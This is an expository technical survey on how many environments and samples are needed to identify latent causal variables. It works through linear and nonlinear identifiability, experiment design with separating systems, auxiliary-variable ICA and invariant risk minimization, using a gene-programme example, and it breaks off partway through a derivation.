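# How many environments and samples are needed to identify latent causal variables

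## The problem and its terms

Causal representation learning, a field of machine learning and statistics, tries to recover hidden variables and the cause-and-effect relations among them from measurements that mix those variables. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) called this a central problem for AI because most work on causality starts from variables that someone has already defined, while a camera records only pixels. In *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, Chen, Liu and Wang (2025) trace the field's mathematics back to factor analysis and independent component analysis, two older statistical methods that explain many measurements with a few hidden components.

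The main obstacle is that quite different sets of hidden variables can produce exactly the same data, and collecting more data of the same kind does not help distinguish them. Researchers therefore use several data sets, each with some change to the hidden variables, and ask how many they need. Since 2024 they have also asked how large each data set must be.

### The model

A laboratory that measures gene activity in single cells records, for each cell, an expression count for each of several thousand genes. Biologists suspect that a much smaller number of gene programmes (groups of genes that rise and fall together) drives these counts, and that the programmes influence one another. For example, a stress response might trigger growth arrest, which might cut the production of ribosomes. Nobody measures the programmes themselves. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires,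 Seigal and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example, in which the hidden variables make up the internal state of a cell, such as protein concentrations and the positions of organelles, and tests its method on single-cell RNA measurements.

Write $Z = (Z_1, \dots, Z_d)$ for the latent causal variables, here the programmes, and $X = (X_1, \dots, X_p)$ for the observed variables, here the genes. Usually $p$ is far larger than $d$. The linear version of the model, in the form that Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, give it, has two equations:

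$$Z = A^{\top} Z + \nu, \qquad X = BZ.$$

The equation for $Z$ is a linear structural equation model. Each latent variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus a noise term, and the noise terms $\nu_1, \dots, \nu_d$ are independent of one another. The entry $a_{uv}$ of $A$ is nonzero exactly when $Z_u$ is a direct cause, or parent, of $Z_v$. Drawing an arrow from $Z_u$ to $Z_v$ for each nonzero $a_{uv}$ gives the latent causal graph, which must contain no cycles. The equation for $X$ is the mixing function, here a $p \times d$ matrix $B$ whose $j$-th column lists how strongly each gene responds to programme $j$. These columns are linearly independent, so knowing $B$ would be enough to compute $Z$ exactly from $X$, but $B$ is unknown.

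The model $X = BZ$ has no measurement error, but real expression counts have a lot of it, so the model is an idealisation even if the true relationship is linear. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, drop linearity. In their version each $Z_i$ is an arbitrary function of its parents and its noise term, and a smooth function $f$ with a smooth inverse replaces $B$. They still require that $X$ determines $Z$ once $f$ is known, and they assume that the learner knows $d$. In the noise-free linear model the learner can compute $d$ from the data, because $d$ equals the rank of the covariance matrix of $X$.

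### Why one data set is not enough

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a statistical model as identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of observations. It gives a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and prints "heads" if the number is not negative. The frequency of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so more tosses improve the estimate of that ratio but cannot determine $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately.

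The gene model has the same defect, and two programmes are enough to see it. Let stress drive arrest with strength $a$, so that $Z_1 = \nu_1$ and $Z_2 = aZ_1 + \nu_2$, and let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the two columns of $B$. Then

$$X = b_1 Z_1 + b_2 Z_2 = (b_1 + a b_2)\,\nu_1 + b_2\,\nu_2.$$

The right-hand side is also a valid model and gives the same counts in every cell, but its two programmes, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, are *independent* and its mixing matrix is different. In the original model, stress affects some genes directly and others through arrest, whereas in this one it affects all of those genes directly and is unrelated to arrest.

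The same rewriting works for any number of variables. Since the graph has no cycles, the structural equations have the solution $Z = (I - A^{\top})^{-1}\nu$. With $\Omega$ for the diagonal matrix of noise variances, the covariance matrix of the observed variables is

$$\Sigma_X = B(I-A^{\top})^{-1}\,\Omega\,(I-A)^{-1}B^{\top} = \tilde B \tilde B^{\top}, \qquad \tilde B = B(I-A^{\top})^{-1}\Omega^{1/2}.$$

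The longer expression comes from causally linked latent variables mixed by $B$, but $\tilde B \tilde B^{\top}$ is also the covariance that independent latent variables of unit variance would have after mixing by $\tilde B$. If the noise is Gaussian, so is $X$, and since a mean and a covariance matrix determine a Gaussian distribution, no statistic can distinguish the two models. Even $\tilde B$ is ambiguous, because $\tilde B U$ gives the same product for every rotation $U$. This is the factor rotation problem of factor analysis. Hyvärinen and colleagues also point out that with $d$ observed and $d$ latent variables, the covariance matrix supplies about $d^2/2$ distinct numbers, while the mixing matrix has $d^2$ unknown entries.

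If at most one noise term is Gaussian, independent component analysis removes the rotation and recovers the columns of $\tilde B$ up to their order and scale. This is enough to find the causal graph when the variables are observed directly, but not when they are latent. Let $M = B(I - A^{\top})^{-1}$. For any acyclic matrix $A'$, setting $B' = M(I - A'^{\top})$ gives $B'(I - A'^{\top})^{-1} = M$, so the pair $(A', B')$ fits the data exactly as well as the true pair. Every acyclic graph on $d$ variables therefore remains possible, including the graph with no arrows.

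With nonlinear mixing things get worse. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if the mixing function can be anything, there are always infinitely many ways to write the data as a mixture of independent components. Their proof generalises a construction that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s, and in two dimensions it takes two lines:

$$y_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1), \qquad y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

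Here $y_1$ is a cell's percentile on the first gene, and $y_2$ is its percentile on the second gene among cells with the same value of the first. For every value of $y_1$, $y_2$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so the two are independent. They therefore qualify as a pair of "hidden causes", though they may have no meaningful relation to the true ones. Rotating the data before applying the recipe gives another pair, and there are infinitely many rotations.

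Assuming more about the distribution of the latent variables does not make them identifiable from independent draws from one fixed distribution. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) explains why. The Darmois construction returns independent components even when the true latent variables are dependent. Even if the latent variables are independent and their distribution is known exactly, transforming each to a Gaussian, rotating, and transforming back mixes the variables without changing their distribution. The causal problem includes the independent one as a special case (a graph with no arrows), so the same impossibility applies to it. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) states that causal representations cannot be learned from low-level data such as pixels if the data are only observational.

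All of this assumes that the mixing function or the causal model is unrestricted. Hyvärinen and Pajunen also showed that in two dimensions the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing function is conformal (angle-preserving) and some further assumptions hold. According to Chen and colleagues, Welch and colleagues showed in 2024 that latent variables can be recovered from observational data in layers that follow the causal order, and proved that no finer separation is possible. Under strong assumptions, a learner can therefore infer something about the latent variables from one data set, but generally cannot recover them individually.

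### Environments and interventions

An environment is a data set drawn with the same mixing function but a changed distribution of $Z$. For example, one environment might be a dish of untreated cells and another a dish of cells exposed to a drug. The genes respond to the programmes in the same way in both dishes, and only the behaviour of the programmes differs. The two dishes contain different cells, so the measurements are unpaired. Brehmer and colleagues made the stronger assumption that measurements come in pairs, taken before and after a change to the same underlying state. Squires and colleagues consider unpaired data more realistic in biology.

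If the distributions could differ in arbitrary ways, further environments would teach the learner little. Most of the theory therefore assumes that the differences come from interventions. The density of the latent variables is a product of one factor per variable, $p_i(z_i \mid z_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})$, where $\mathrm{pa}(i)$ stands for the parents of $Z_i$. An intervention replaces some of these factors and leaves the others alone:

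$$p^{(k)}(z) = \prod_{i \in I(k)} p^{(k)}_i(z_i \mid z_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}) \prod_{i \notin I(k)} p_i(z_i \mid z_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}).$$

The set $I(k)$ contains the intervention targets of environment $k$. The learner usually does not know these targets. An intervention is single-node if it has one target and multi-node if it has several. A single-node intervention is hard to achieve with a drug, because the drug must alter only one mechanism in the cell. Squires and colleagues concede that many small molecules will not be so selective and suggest filtering for those that are. Lee and colleagues give combinatorial CRISPR experiments, which disturb several genes at once, as an example of multi-node interventions.

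Interventions also differ in how much they do to a target:

- A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes and may leave the dependence in place. A drug that makes the arrest programme respond more weakly to stress would be one.
- A perfect intervention, which many papers call hard, cuts the variable off from its causes but leaves it random. The arrest programme would still vary from cell to cell, for reasons unrelated to stress.
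- A do-intervention fixes the variable at a constant. Silencing the arrest programme completely in every cell comes close.

Squires and colleagues list these interventions from most to least general. A theorem that applies to all soft interventions also applies to perfect ones, but it does not necessarily apply to do-interventions. Many proofs assume that every latent variable has a density or a positive noise variance, and a do-intervention, which sets a variable to a constant, leaves it with neither.

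In the two-programme example, an intervention can rule out the rival model. Suppose a perfect intervention removes the effect of stress on arrest, so that $Z_2 = \nu_2'$ and $X = b_1\nu_1 + b_2\nu_2'$. The rival model must keep its mixing columns, $b_1 + ab_2$ and $b_2$, because mixing is the same in every environment. To reproduce the new data, its second programme would have to equal $\nu_2' - a\nu_1$, which depends on the first. The two programmes in the rival model were independent before the intervention, and a perfect intervention cannot create a dependence on another variable, so the rival is ruled out. The kind of intervention matters as well as the number of environments. If the intervention had changed only the variance of $\nu_2$, the rival would have fitted both environments, and Squires and colleagues give a numerical example of this.

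### Grades of identifiability

No method can recover $Z$ completely, because the labels and units of the latent variables are arbitrary. Doubling a programme's level and halving its column in $B$, for example, changes nothing observable. In the linear model, the best attainable result is recovery up to order and scale, meaning that each recovered variable is a nonzero multiple of one true variable and the recovered graph is the true graph with its nodes relabelled. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, call this perfect identifiability. In nonlinear models, each variable can be recovered only up to an arbitrary invertible function. A learner may then recover the logarithm or the cube of the stress level, so it cannot determine that one cell is twice as stressed as another. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that interventional data cannot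 remove this ambiguity.

Under weaker guarantees, a recovered variable may be a mixture of the true variable and some of its causes. In the two-programme example, let $W_2 = Z_2 - cZ_1$ for some $c$, where $Z_1$ is stress and $Z_2$ is arrest. If a soft intervention changes the effect of stress on arrest from $a$ to $a'$, then $W_2$ depends on stress with strength $a - c$ before the intervention and $a' - c$ after it. For almost every $c$, this looks like a soft intervention on a variable with the same parent, so $W_2$ cannot be distinguished from $Z_2$ using the data. Under a perfect intervention, $a' = 0$, and $W_2$ would still depend on stress afterwards unless $c = 0$.

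How far the mixing can spread depends on the graph. In one common grade, a recovered variable may contain its "surrounding" parents, which are parents that also directly cause all its children. Mixing in such a parent changes only the weights on existing arrows, so the graph is still recovered exactly. A weaker grade is recovery up to ancestors, in which a recovered variable may contain anything upstream of it. The graph is then known only up to its transitive closure, which has an arrow from $Z_j$ to $Z_i$ whenever a directed path leads from $Z_j$ to $Z_i$. For the chain from stress ($Z_1$) to arrest ($Z_2$) to ribosome production ($Z_3$), the grades apply as follows.

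| Grade | Recovered arrest variable | Recovered ribosome variable | Recovered graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to order and scale | multiple of $Z_2$ | multiple of $Z_3$ | exact |
| Mixing with surrounding parents | multiple of $Z_2$ | mixture of $Z_3$ and $Z_2$ | exact |
| Up to ancestors | mixture of $Z_2$ and $Z_1$ | mixture of $Z_3$, $Z_2$ and $Z_1$ | adds a possible arrow $Z_1 \to Z_3$ |

A biologist with only the weakest guarantee would learn that stress comes before arrest and arrest before the fall in ribosomes. The biologist would not learn whether stress also acts on ribosomes directly, and the variable labelled "ribosome production" might partly measure stress.

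### Environments, samples and notation

Identifiability theorems assume that the learner has unlimited data and so knows the exact distribution of $X$ in every environment. The number of environments such a theorem requires is the environment complexity. The sample complexity is the number of cells the laboratory must measure to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. One of these numbers can be small while the other is impractically large. For example, many identifiability proofs depend on whether some matrix built from covariances has rank one or rank two, but a matrix estimated from finite samples almost never has the exact rank of the true one. The learner has to decide which small estimated values are really zero, and that may take very many samples if the interventions are weak.

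For several years the theory dealt almost entirely with environments. *Sample Complexity of Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Acartürk, Varici and colleagues, 2024) presented the first sample complexity analysis for learning from interventions, and described all earlier guarantees as applying only to infinite samples.

In this report, $d$ is the number of latent variables, $p$ is the number of observed variables, and $B$ is the mixing matrix. $K$ is the number of interventional environments, not counting the observational environment, which has no interventions. $N$ is the number of samples per environment and $n$ is the total, so $n = (K+1)N$ when there is one observational data set and all data sets are the same size. Notation varies across papers, sometimes confusingly. For example, $d$ is the number of latent variables in some papers and the number of observed variables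 in others.

| Work | Latent variables | Observed variables | Mixing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | $d$ | $p$ | $G$ |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | $n$ | $d$ | $f$ |
| Varici and colleagues | $n$ | $d$ | $g$ |
| Chen and colleagues | $d$ | $p$ | $H$ |
| Lee and colleagues | $d$ | $p$ | $B$ |

Papers also count environments differently. Squires and colleagues count $d+1$ contexts, which is $K = d$ in this report's convention. Chen and colleagues use $K$ for the total number of environments, without singling out an observational one.

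## Early counts: experiments on observed variables and auxiliary signals, 2005 to 2020

Researchers asked how many experiments are needed to identify a causal graph over observed variables well before they asked the same question about latent variables. With observed variables, the experimenter measures the causal variables directly and chooses which ones to change. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012), a 2005 paper cited here by the year of its online copy, showed that about $\log_2 d$ experiments are enough for $d$ variables if each experiment can change many variables at once, and that some graphs need that many. If each experiment changes only one variable, the number rises to $d-1$.

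### Tests on pairs of variables

An experiment in this setting randomises some of the variables, independently of one another, and leaves the rest alone, so it is a perfect intervention with known targets. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that the graph has no cycles and that no unmeasured variable causes two of the measured ones. They also assume that the learner knows, without sampling error, which variables are independent in each experiment, and that these independences come from the graph and not from numerical coincidence.

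What an experiment reveals about a pair $V_1, V_2$ depends on how many of the two it randomises:

- If it randomises only $V_1$, the two stay associated, whatever else the learner conditions on, exactly when $V_1$ is a direct cause of $V_2$. If they do not, either $V_2$ causes $V_1$ or there is no arrow between them. This is a directional test.
- If it randomises neither, the learner finds out whether an arrow joins them, but in general not which way it points. This is an adjacency test.
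- If it randomises both, the learner finds out nothing about the pair.

Every pair therefore needs a directional test, plus either an adjacency test or a second directional test in the opposite direction. An experiment that randomises $m$ of the $d$ variables is a directional test for $m(d-m)$ pairs. This is $d-1$ pairs when $m=1$ and $d^2/4$ when $m=d/2$, which is why randomising many variables at once saves so many experiments.

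A binary code provides all the directional tests. Give each variable a different binary number, and let experiment $j$ randomise the variables whose $j$-th digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, and the experiment for that digit randomises exactly one of the two variables. Four variables need two digits:

| Variable | Code | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V_1$ | 00 | observed | observed |
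| $V_2$ | 01 | observed | randomised |
| $V_3$ | 10 | randomised | observed |
| $V_4$ | 11 | randomised | randomised |

These two experiments settle every pair among $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$. But both cut all the arrows into $V_4$, so $V_1 \to V_4$ looks the same as no arrow. One purely observational data set supplies the missing adjacency tests and brings the total to three. The general count is $\lfloor \log_2 d \rfloor + 1$. The extra data set is needed only when $d$ is a power of two, since otherwise there are enough codes to avoid randomising any variable in every experiment.

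No design does better in the worst case, a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables. Each experiment splits a group of variables into a randomised part and an observed part, and it cannot test the direction of arrows within either part. The largest untested group therefore shrinks by half at best. If each experiment randomises only one variable, the experimenter can skip only one, because the direction of an arrow between two skipped variables could remain unknown. Eberhardt and colleagues add that choosing each single-variable experiment based on earlier results does not reduce the number needed in the worst case.

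Real experiments usually randomise more than one variable but fewer than half of them. When each experiment can randomise at most $m < d/2$ of the $d$ variables, Eberhardt and colleagues give the number of experiments as $(d/m - 1) + (d/2m)\log_2 m$, which is 19 for 64 variables and a limit of eight. They state that this number is necessary as well as sufficient, but 14 experiments are enough in this example. Each variable gets a different two-digit label made from the digits 0 to 7. For each position and each nonzero digit, one experiment randomises the eight variables with that digit in that position. Any two variables differ in some digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them without the other.

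The worst case can also require far more experiments than the typical one. Eberhardt (2012), in *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery*, conjectured that after learning everything possible from observational data, the number of further experiments needed depends only on the size of the largest group of variables that are all joined to one another. If that group has $c$ members, $\lceil \log_2 c \rceil$ experiments are enough. In a chain of a thousand variables, the largest such group is a pair, and one experiment that randomises every second variable gives the direction of every arrow. According to Acharya, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Testing Causal Models with Interventions*, Hauser and Bühlmann later found the minimum number of interventions for the case without hidden common causes.

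Eberhardt and colleagues acknowledged that their bounds are "combinatorial rather than statistical". Acharya and colleagues gave sample sizes for a related problem, in which the graph is already known and the learner wants to predict the effect of every possible intervention on discrete variables. If each variable has few parents and hidden common causes link only small groups, $O(\log d)$ interventions suffice, with roughly $d^2/\varepsilon^4$ samples from each for an error of at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the number of interventions must also grow with $\log d$, even if the learner chooses them one after another.

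### Separating and strongly separating systems

Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2013), in *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery*, pointed out that mathematicians had solved much of the design problem decades earlier under other names. A set of experiments is a separating system if, for every pair of variables, some experiment randomises exactly one of them. It is a strongly separating system (Hyttinen and colleagues mostly write "completely separating") if, for every pair, one experiment randomises the first variable and not the second, and another does the reverse.

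In terms of codes, a system is separating if all codes differ, and Alfréd Rényi noted in 1961 that this takes $\lceil \log_2 d \rceil$ experiments. It is strongly separating if the set of experiments that randomise one variable never contains the set that randomises another. The system in the four-variable table is not strongly separating, since $V_4$ is randomised whenever $V_2$ is. The design that uses the fewest experiments randomises every variable in the same number of them, about half, with a different selection for each variable. There are six ways to choose two experiments from four, so four experiments can strongly separate six variables, whereas they can separate sixteen. $K$ experiments can strongly separate at most $\binom{K}{\lfloor K/2 \rfloor}$ variables, by a theorem that Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928.

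| Variables | One variable per experiment | Separating system, with observational data if needed | Strongly separating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 99 | 7 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 | 13 |

With a separating system and an observational data set, the learner must still assume there are no cycles, hidden common causes or coincidental independences. Hyttinen and colleagues report that, in a linear model, a strongly separating system identifies the graph among the observed variables without any of these three assumptions, and it requires only a few more experiments. Lee and colleagues later imposed the strong separation condition on interventions whose targets are latent.

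All of these designs assume that the experimenter can name a variable, randomise it and measure the others. A biologist who has never measured the stress programme cannot assign it a code. Work on latent variables instead used environments that differ in ways the learner does not choose.

### Independent components with an auxiliary signal

Spurious solutions such as the Darmois construction had held back nonlinear independent component analysis. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) avoids them by dividing a time series into segments. It assumes that the latent variables are independent of one another within each segment and that their distributions, for example their variances, change from segment to segment. A neural network is trained to predict which segment each observation came from. To do this as well as possible,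 the network has to learn how the distributions differ, and the paper proves that its last hidden layer then contains a fixed function of each latent variable, such as its square, up to an invertible linear map. Ordinary linear independent component analysis can undo this map.

The segment number is an example of an auxiliary signal $u$, an extra observed quantity that affects the latent variables. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, let $u$ be a class label, the recent past of the series or a second kind of measurement. When $u$ takes a few distinct values, each value is an environment. In the gene example, $u$ might be the drug the laboratory added to the dish.

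Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, gave the version that later work cites most often for its count. They assume that each latent variable, given $u$, has a distribution from an exponential family:

$$p(z_i \mid u) = \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{C_i(u)} \exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big].$$

The functions $T_{ij}$, called sufficient statistics, are the same for every $u$, and only their weights $\lambda_{ij}(u)$ change. The term $C_i(u)$ makes the density integrate to one. The number of statistics per variable is $k$. A Gaussian variable whose mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ both change has $k=2$, with statistics $z$ and $z^2$ and weights $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $-1/(2\sigma^2)$. If its mean stays at zero and only the variance changes, $k=1$.

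The count comes from a subtraction. Write $z = f^{-1}(x)$ for the latent values behind an observation $x$, and compare the log-density of $x$ under a signal value $u_l$ with its log-density under a reference value $u_0$:

$$\log \frac{p(x \mid u_l)}{p(x \mid u_0)} = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\big[\lambda_{ij}(u_l) - \lambda_{ij}(u_0)\big] + \text{constant}_l.$$

The factors $Q_i$ and the volume change caused by the mixing function are the same for both signal values, so they cancel. The left-hand side depends only on the distribution of the data, so any rival model that fits must reproduce it. This leaves one linear equation in the $dk$ quantities $T_{ij}(z_i)$ for each signal value other than the reference. With $dk+1$ signal values, including the reference, the learner can solve for all $dk$ quantities, provided that the $dk \times dk$ matrix $L$ of weight differences is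 invertible. The true statistics are then a linear function of the rival model's statistics: $T(z) = A\,\tilde T(\tilde z) + c$.

For $d$ Gaussian latent variables with changing mean and variance, $2d+1$ environments are sufficient under the theorem's assumptions. Ten gene programmes could therefore be identified with 21 dishes, although the theorem does not prove that fewer would fail.

The rank condition is that $L$ is invertible, which depends on how the dishes differ as well as how many there are. For two zero-mean Gaussian programmes, three dishes with different variances satisfy the condition if the second programme's variance is always the square of the first's, but no number of dishes is enough if it is always twice the first's. Khemakhem and colleagues show that weights drawn independently at random satisfy the condition with probability one, though an invertible matrix can still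 be so close to singular that the equations are useless with real data.

Getting from the linear map $A$ to separate variables takes one more step. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that each recovered variable is a function of a single true one if each variable has two or more statistics and both $f$ and the statistics are smooth enough. With one statistic, the same holds if that statistic is not monotonic, as with $z^2$. The result fails for Gaussians whose means change while their variances stay fixed, because rescaling these variables to unit variance and rotating them gives independent Gaussians of unit variance again, only with different means. Even a thousand dishes that differ only in this way would leave the rotation undetermined.

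Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner reached a count of $2d+1$ values of the signal without assuming an exponential family. Their unknowns are the first and second derivatives of each variable's log-density, and the signal must change all $2d$ of them in sufficiently different ways. They thought Gaussians with changing mean and variance were too simple for their theorem, but a later theorem by Khemakhem and colleagues covers that family.

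In simulations, Khemakhem and colleagues used five latent variables and 40 segments of 1,000 observations each. With two statistics per variable, their theorem would require only 11 segments. Their model was a variational autoencoder (a neural network that learns to generate data from latent variables) with access to the segment label. It recovered the latent variables with an average correlation above 0.95. An ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants, none of which used the label, failed to recover them.

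### Why the theorem excludes causal links

These results apply only to latent variables that do not influence one another, so that the latent causal graph has no arrows, because they assume the factorisation $p(z \mid u) = \prod_i p(z_i \mid u)$. If stress drives growth arrest, then within a single dish the more stressed cells are also the more arrested ones, and the factorisation fails. The variables may still be correlated in the pooled data, but only because the signal affects them all, as when a drug raises both stress and arrest.

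The theorem can instead be applied to the noise terms $\nu_i$, which are independent even when the latent variables are not, but only if the causal mechanisms stay fixed and just the noise distributions change. An intervention that weakens the effect of stress on arrest changes the map from $\nu$ to $X$, which the theorem requires to be the same for every $u$. Even when the theorem applies, the learner recovers $\nu$ and not $Z$, so the graph remains as undetermined as in the linear case.

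Noise terms are more useful when the causal variables are observed. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, then $X_1$ is independent of the noise term of $X_2$, and the learner can check this because both are available. When the causal variables are latent, the learner has nothing to compare the noise terms with. Khemakhem and colleagues used such independence tests on brain scans of the hippocampus. Two of the arrows they found were anatomically impossible as direct links but corresponded to indirect effects.

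### Observed variables with a single latent parent

An older approach allows causal links among latent variables and needs only one environment, but it restricts the mixing. Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2006), in *Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models*, looked for groups of observed variables that share one latent parent, where each variable depends only on that parent and its own independent noise. Later papers call such variables pure children. A gene that responds only to the stress programme would be a pure child.

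Pure children leave a recognisable trace in the covariances. If $X_j = c_j Z_1 + \varepsilon_j$ for four genes with independent errors, then $\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j) = c_i c_j \mathrm{Var}(Z_1)$ for any two of them, and so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2)\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_3,X_4) = \mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_3)\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_2,X_4).$$

The learner can check this equation without observing $Z_1$. Three pure children are enough to work out how strongly each responds to its parent, up to the arbitrary scale of $Z_1$, because $\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2)\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_3)/\mathrm{Cov}(X_2,X_3) = c_1^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z_1)$. Covariances between the children of different latent variables then give the correlations among the latent variables, and the learner can search for a causal graph as if those variables had been measured.

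The assumption rules out rival models such as the one in the two-programme example, which has mixing columns $b_1 + ab_2$ and $b_2$. In that model, a gene that originally responded only to arrest responds to both programmes, so it is no longer a pure child. Another gene could replace it as a pure child only if its direct response to stress exactly cancelled its response through arrest.

Silva and colleagues proved that their procedure converges to the right answer as the sample grows. The proof assumes that all dependencies are linear, that no observed variable causes a latent one, and that no exact cancellation hides a dependence. The answer is still less than a full graph. For example, a chain of three latent variables produces the same correlations whether the arrows run forwards, backwards or outwards from the middle. Eberhardt notes that non-Gaussian noise can distinguish such graphs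 when the variables are observed. Otherwise, the learner needs an experiment.

Lee and colleagues describe the pure-child assumption as one of the most common in factor models, and several later identifiability results for causal representations rely on it. The assumption suits questionnaires, where a psychologist writes each item to measure one trait, and it may suit some marker genes. It is hard to defend for images, because a pixel's brightness usually depends on the object, its position and the lighting.

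## How many environments invariant prediction needs, 2019 to 2025

A learner that only has to predict a label doesn't need the latent causal graph if it can tell which features keep the same relation to the label in every environment. Suppose the label is $Y = Z_1 + U$ and a second feature is $Z_2 = gY + V$, where $Z_1$, $U$ and $V$ are independent with variance 1, and $g$ differs between environments. Here $Z_1$ is a stable feature that causes the label, and $Z_2$ is an unstable feature that is an effect of it.

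If all the training data come from an environment with $g = 1$, least squares gives $\hat Y = \tfrac12 Z_1 + \tfrac12 Z_2$, with a mean squared error of 0.5. In a new environment with $g = -1$, the same formula has an error of 3.5, which is worse than the error of 2 from predicting zero every time. A predictor that uses $Z_1$ alone has an error of 1 in both environments.

More data from $g = 1$ would not help, and pooling two environments hardly does. With equal amounts of data from $g = 1$ and $g = 2$, least squares gives both features a weight of 0.4, and its error at $g = -1$ is still 3.12. The learner does better to fit each environment separately and compare the coefficients:

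| Features used | Coefficients at $g = 1$ | Coefficients at $g = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $Z_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $Z_2$ | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/5 and 2/5 |

Only the regression on $Z_1$ is the same in both. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses this comparison to test subsets of the observed variables. It is of little use for images, where every pixel mixes stable and unstable features, so later researchers tried to learn the stable features as well as select them.

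Here $E$ is the total number of training environments, because this literature does not single out an observational one. There are $r$ stable dimensions and $d_s$ unstable ones, which most of the papers call spurious.

### Invariant Risk Minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed looking for a representation of the data on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Let $\Phi$ be the function that turns measurements into features, $w$ the classifier that predicts the label from those features, and $R^e$ the average loss in environment $e$. Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) solves

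$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

The sum rewards accurate prediction, and the constraint is meant to exclude unstable features. Enforcing the constraint requires solving an optimisation problem at every step of the search, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They fix $w$ at the number 1, let $\Phi$ output the prediction itself, and penalise the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to $w$. With squared error, this gradient is zero when the prediction error is uncorrelated with the prediction.

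Their guarantee covers linear representations of $p$ observed variables. If $\Phi$ has rank $r$ and satisfies the constraint in more than

$$p - r + \frac{p}{r}$$

training environments, it satisfies the constraint in all environments that leave the label's own mechanism intact, apart from its noise level. The training environments must also lie in "linear general position", which means roughly that each one removes a further degree of freedom from the possible solutions. Almost all choices of covariance matrices meet this condition. The number is large all the same. With 5,000 genes and a representation of rank 10, it is 5,490.

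The opening example shows why two environments may not be enough. With $g = 1$ and $g = 2$ again, the feature $W = (Z_2 - Z_1)/2$ equals $(U + V)/2$ in the first environment and $Z_1/2 + U + V/2$ in the second. The best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $W$ is 1 in both, so $W$ satisfies the IRM constraint. Its errors are 1.5 and 0.5, which average to 1, the same as the error of $Z_1$. The two features therefore score equally under IRM, although the error of $W$ is 6.5 at $g = -1$. A feature like $W$ exists for any two values of $g$ with a nonzero sum, but a third value rules it out.

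Arjovsky and colleagues called their theorem pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in their experiments. One set of simulations had ten stable features, ten unstable ones and only three training environments, although the theorem would require more than twelve environments. In most cases IRM recovered the right weights orders of magnitude more accurately than ordinary training, which minimises the average error over the pooled data. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) cites two later comparisons in which IRM and its variants did not consistently beat ordinary training, either on realistic data or on simple linear models.

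### When environments do not outnumber the unstable dimensions

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, objected that the IRM theorem does not establish which representation the objective will select and gives no lower bound on the number of environments. They analysed a classification model with unlimited data, in which the label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Given the label, the stable features are Gaussian with mean $Y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ in each direction. The unstable features are Gaussian with mean $Y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, and both $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ change with the environment. The learner receives an invertible function of all the features.

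The construction that defeats IRM relies on a fact about Gaussians. If a single feature has mean $Ym$ and variance $s^2$, the optimal classifier multiplies it by $2m/s^2$. The IRM constraint therefore checks only whether the ratio of mean to variance is the same everywhere, and an unstable feature can pass. Look for a vector $v$ that satisfies

$$v^{\top}\mu_e = \sigma_e^2 \quad \text{for every training environment } e.$$

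These are $E$ linear equations in $d_s$ unknowns, so they have a solution whenever $E \le d_s$ and the means are linearly independent. The combined feature $v^{\top}Z_{\text{unstable}}$ then has mean $Y\sigma_e^2$ and variance $\|v\|^2\sigma_e^2$, and the ratio is $1/\|v\|^2$ in every environment.

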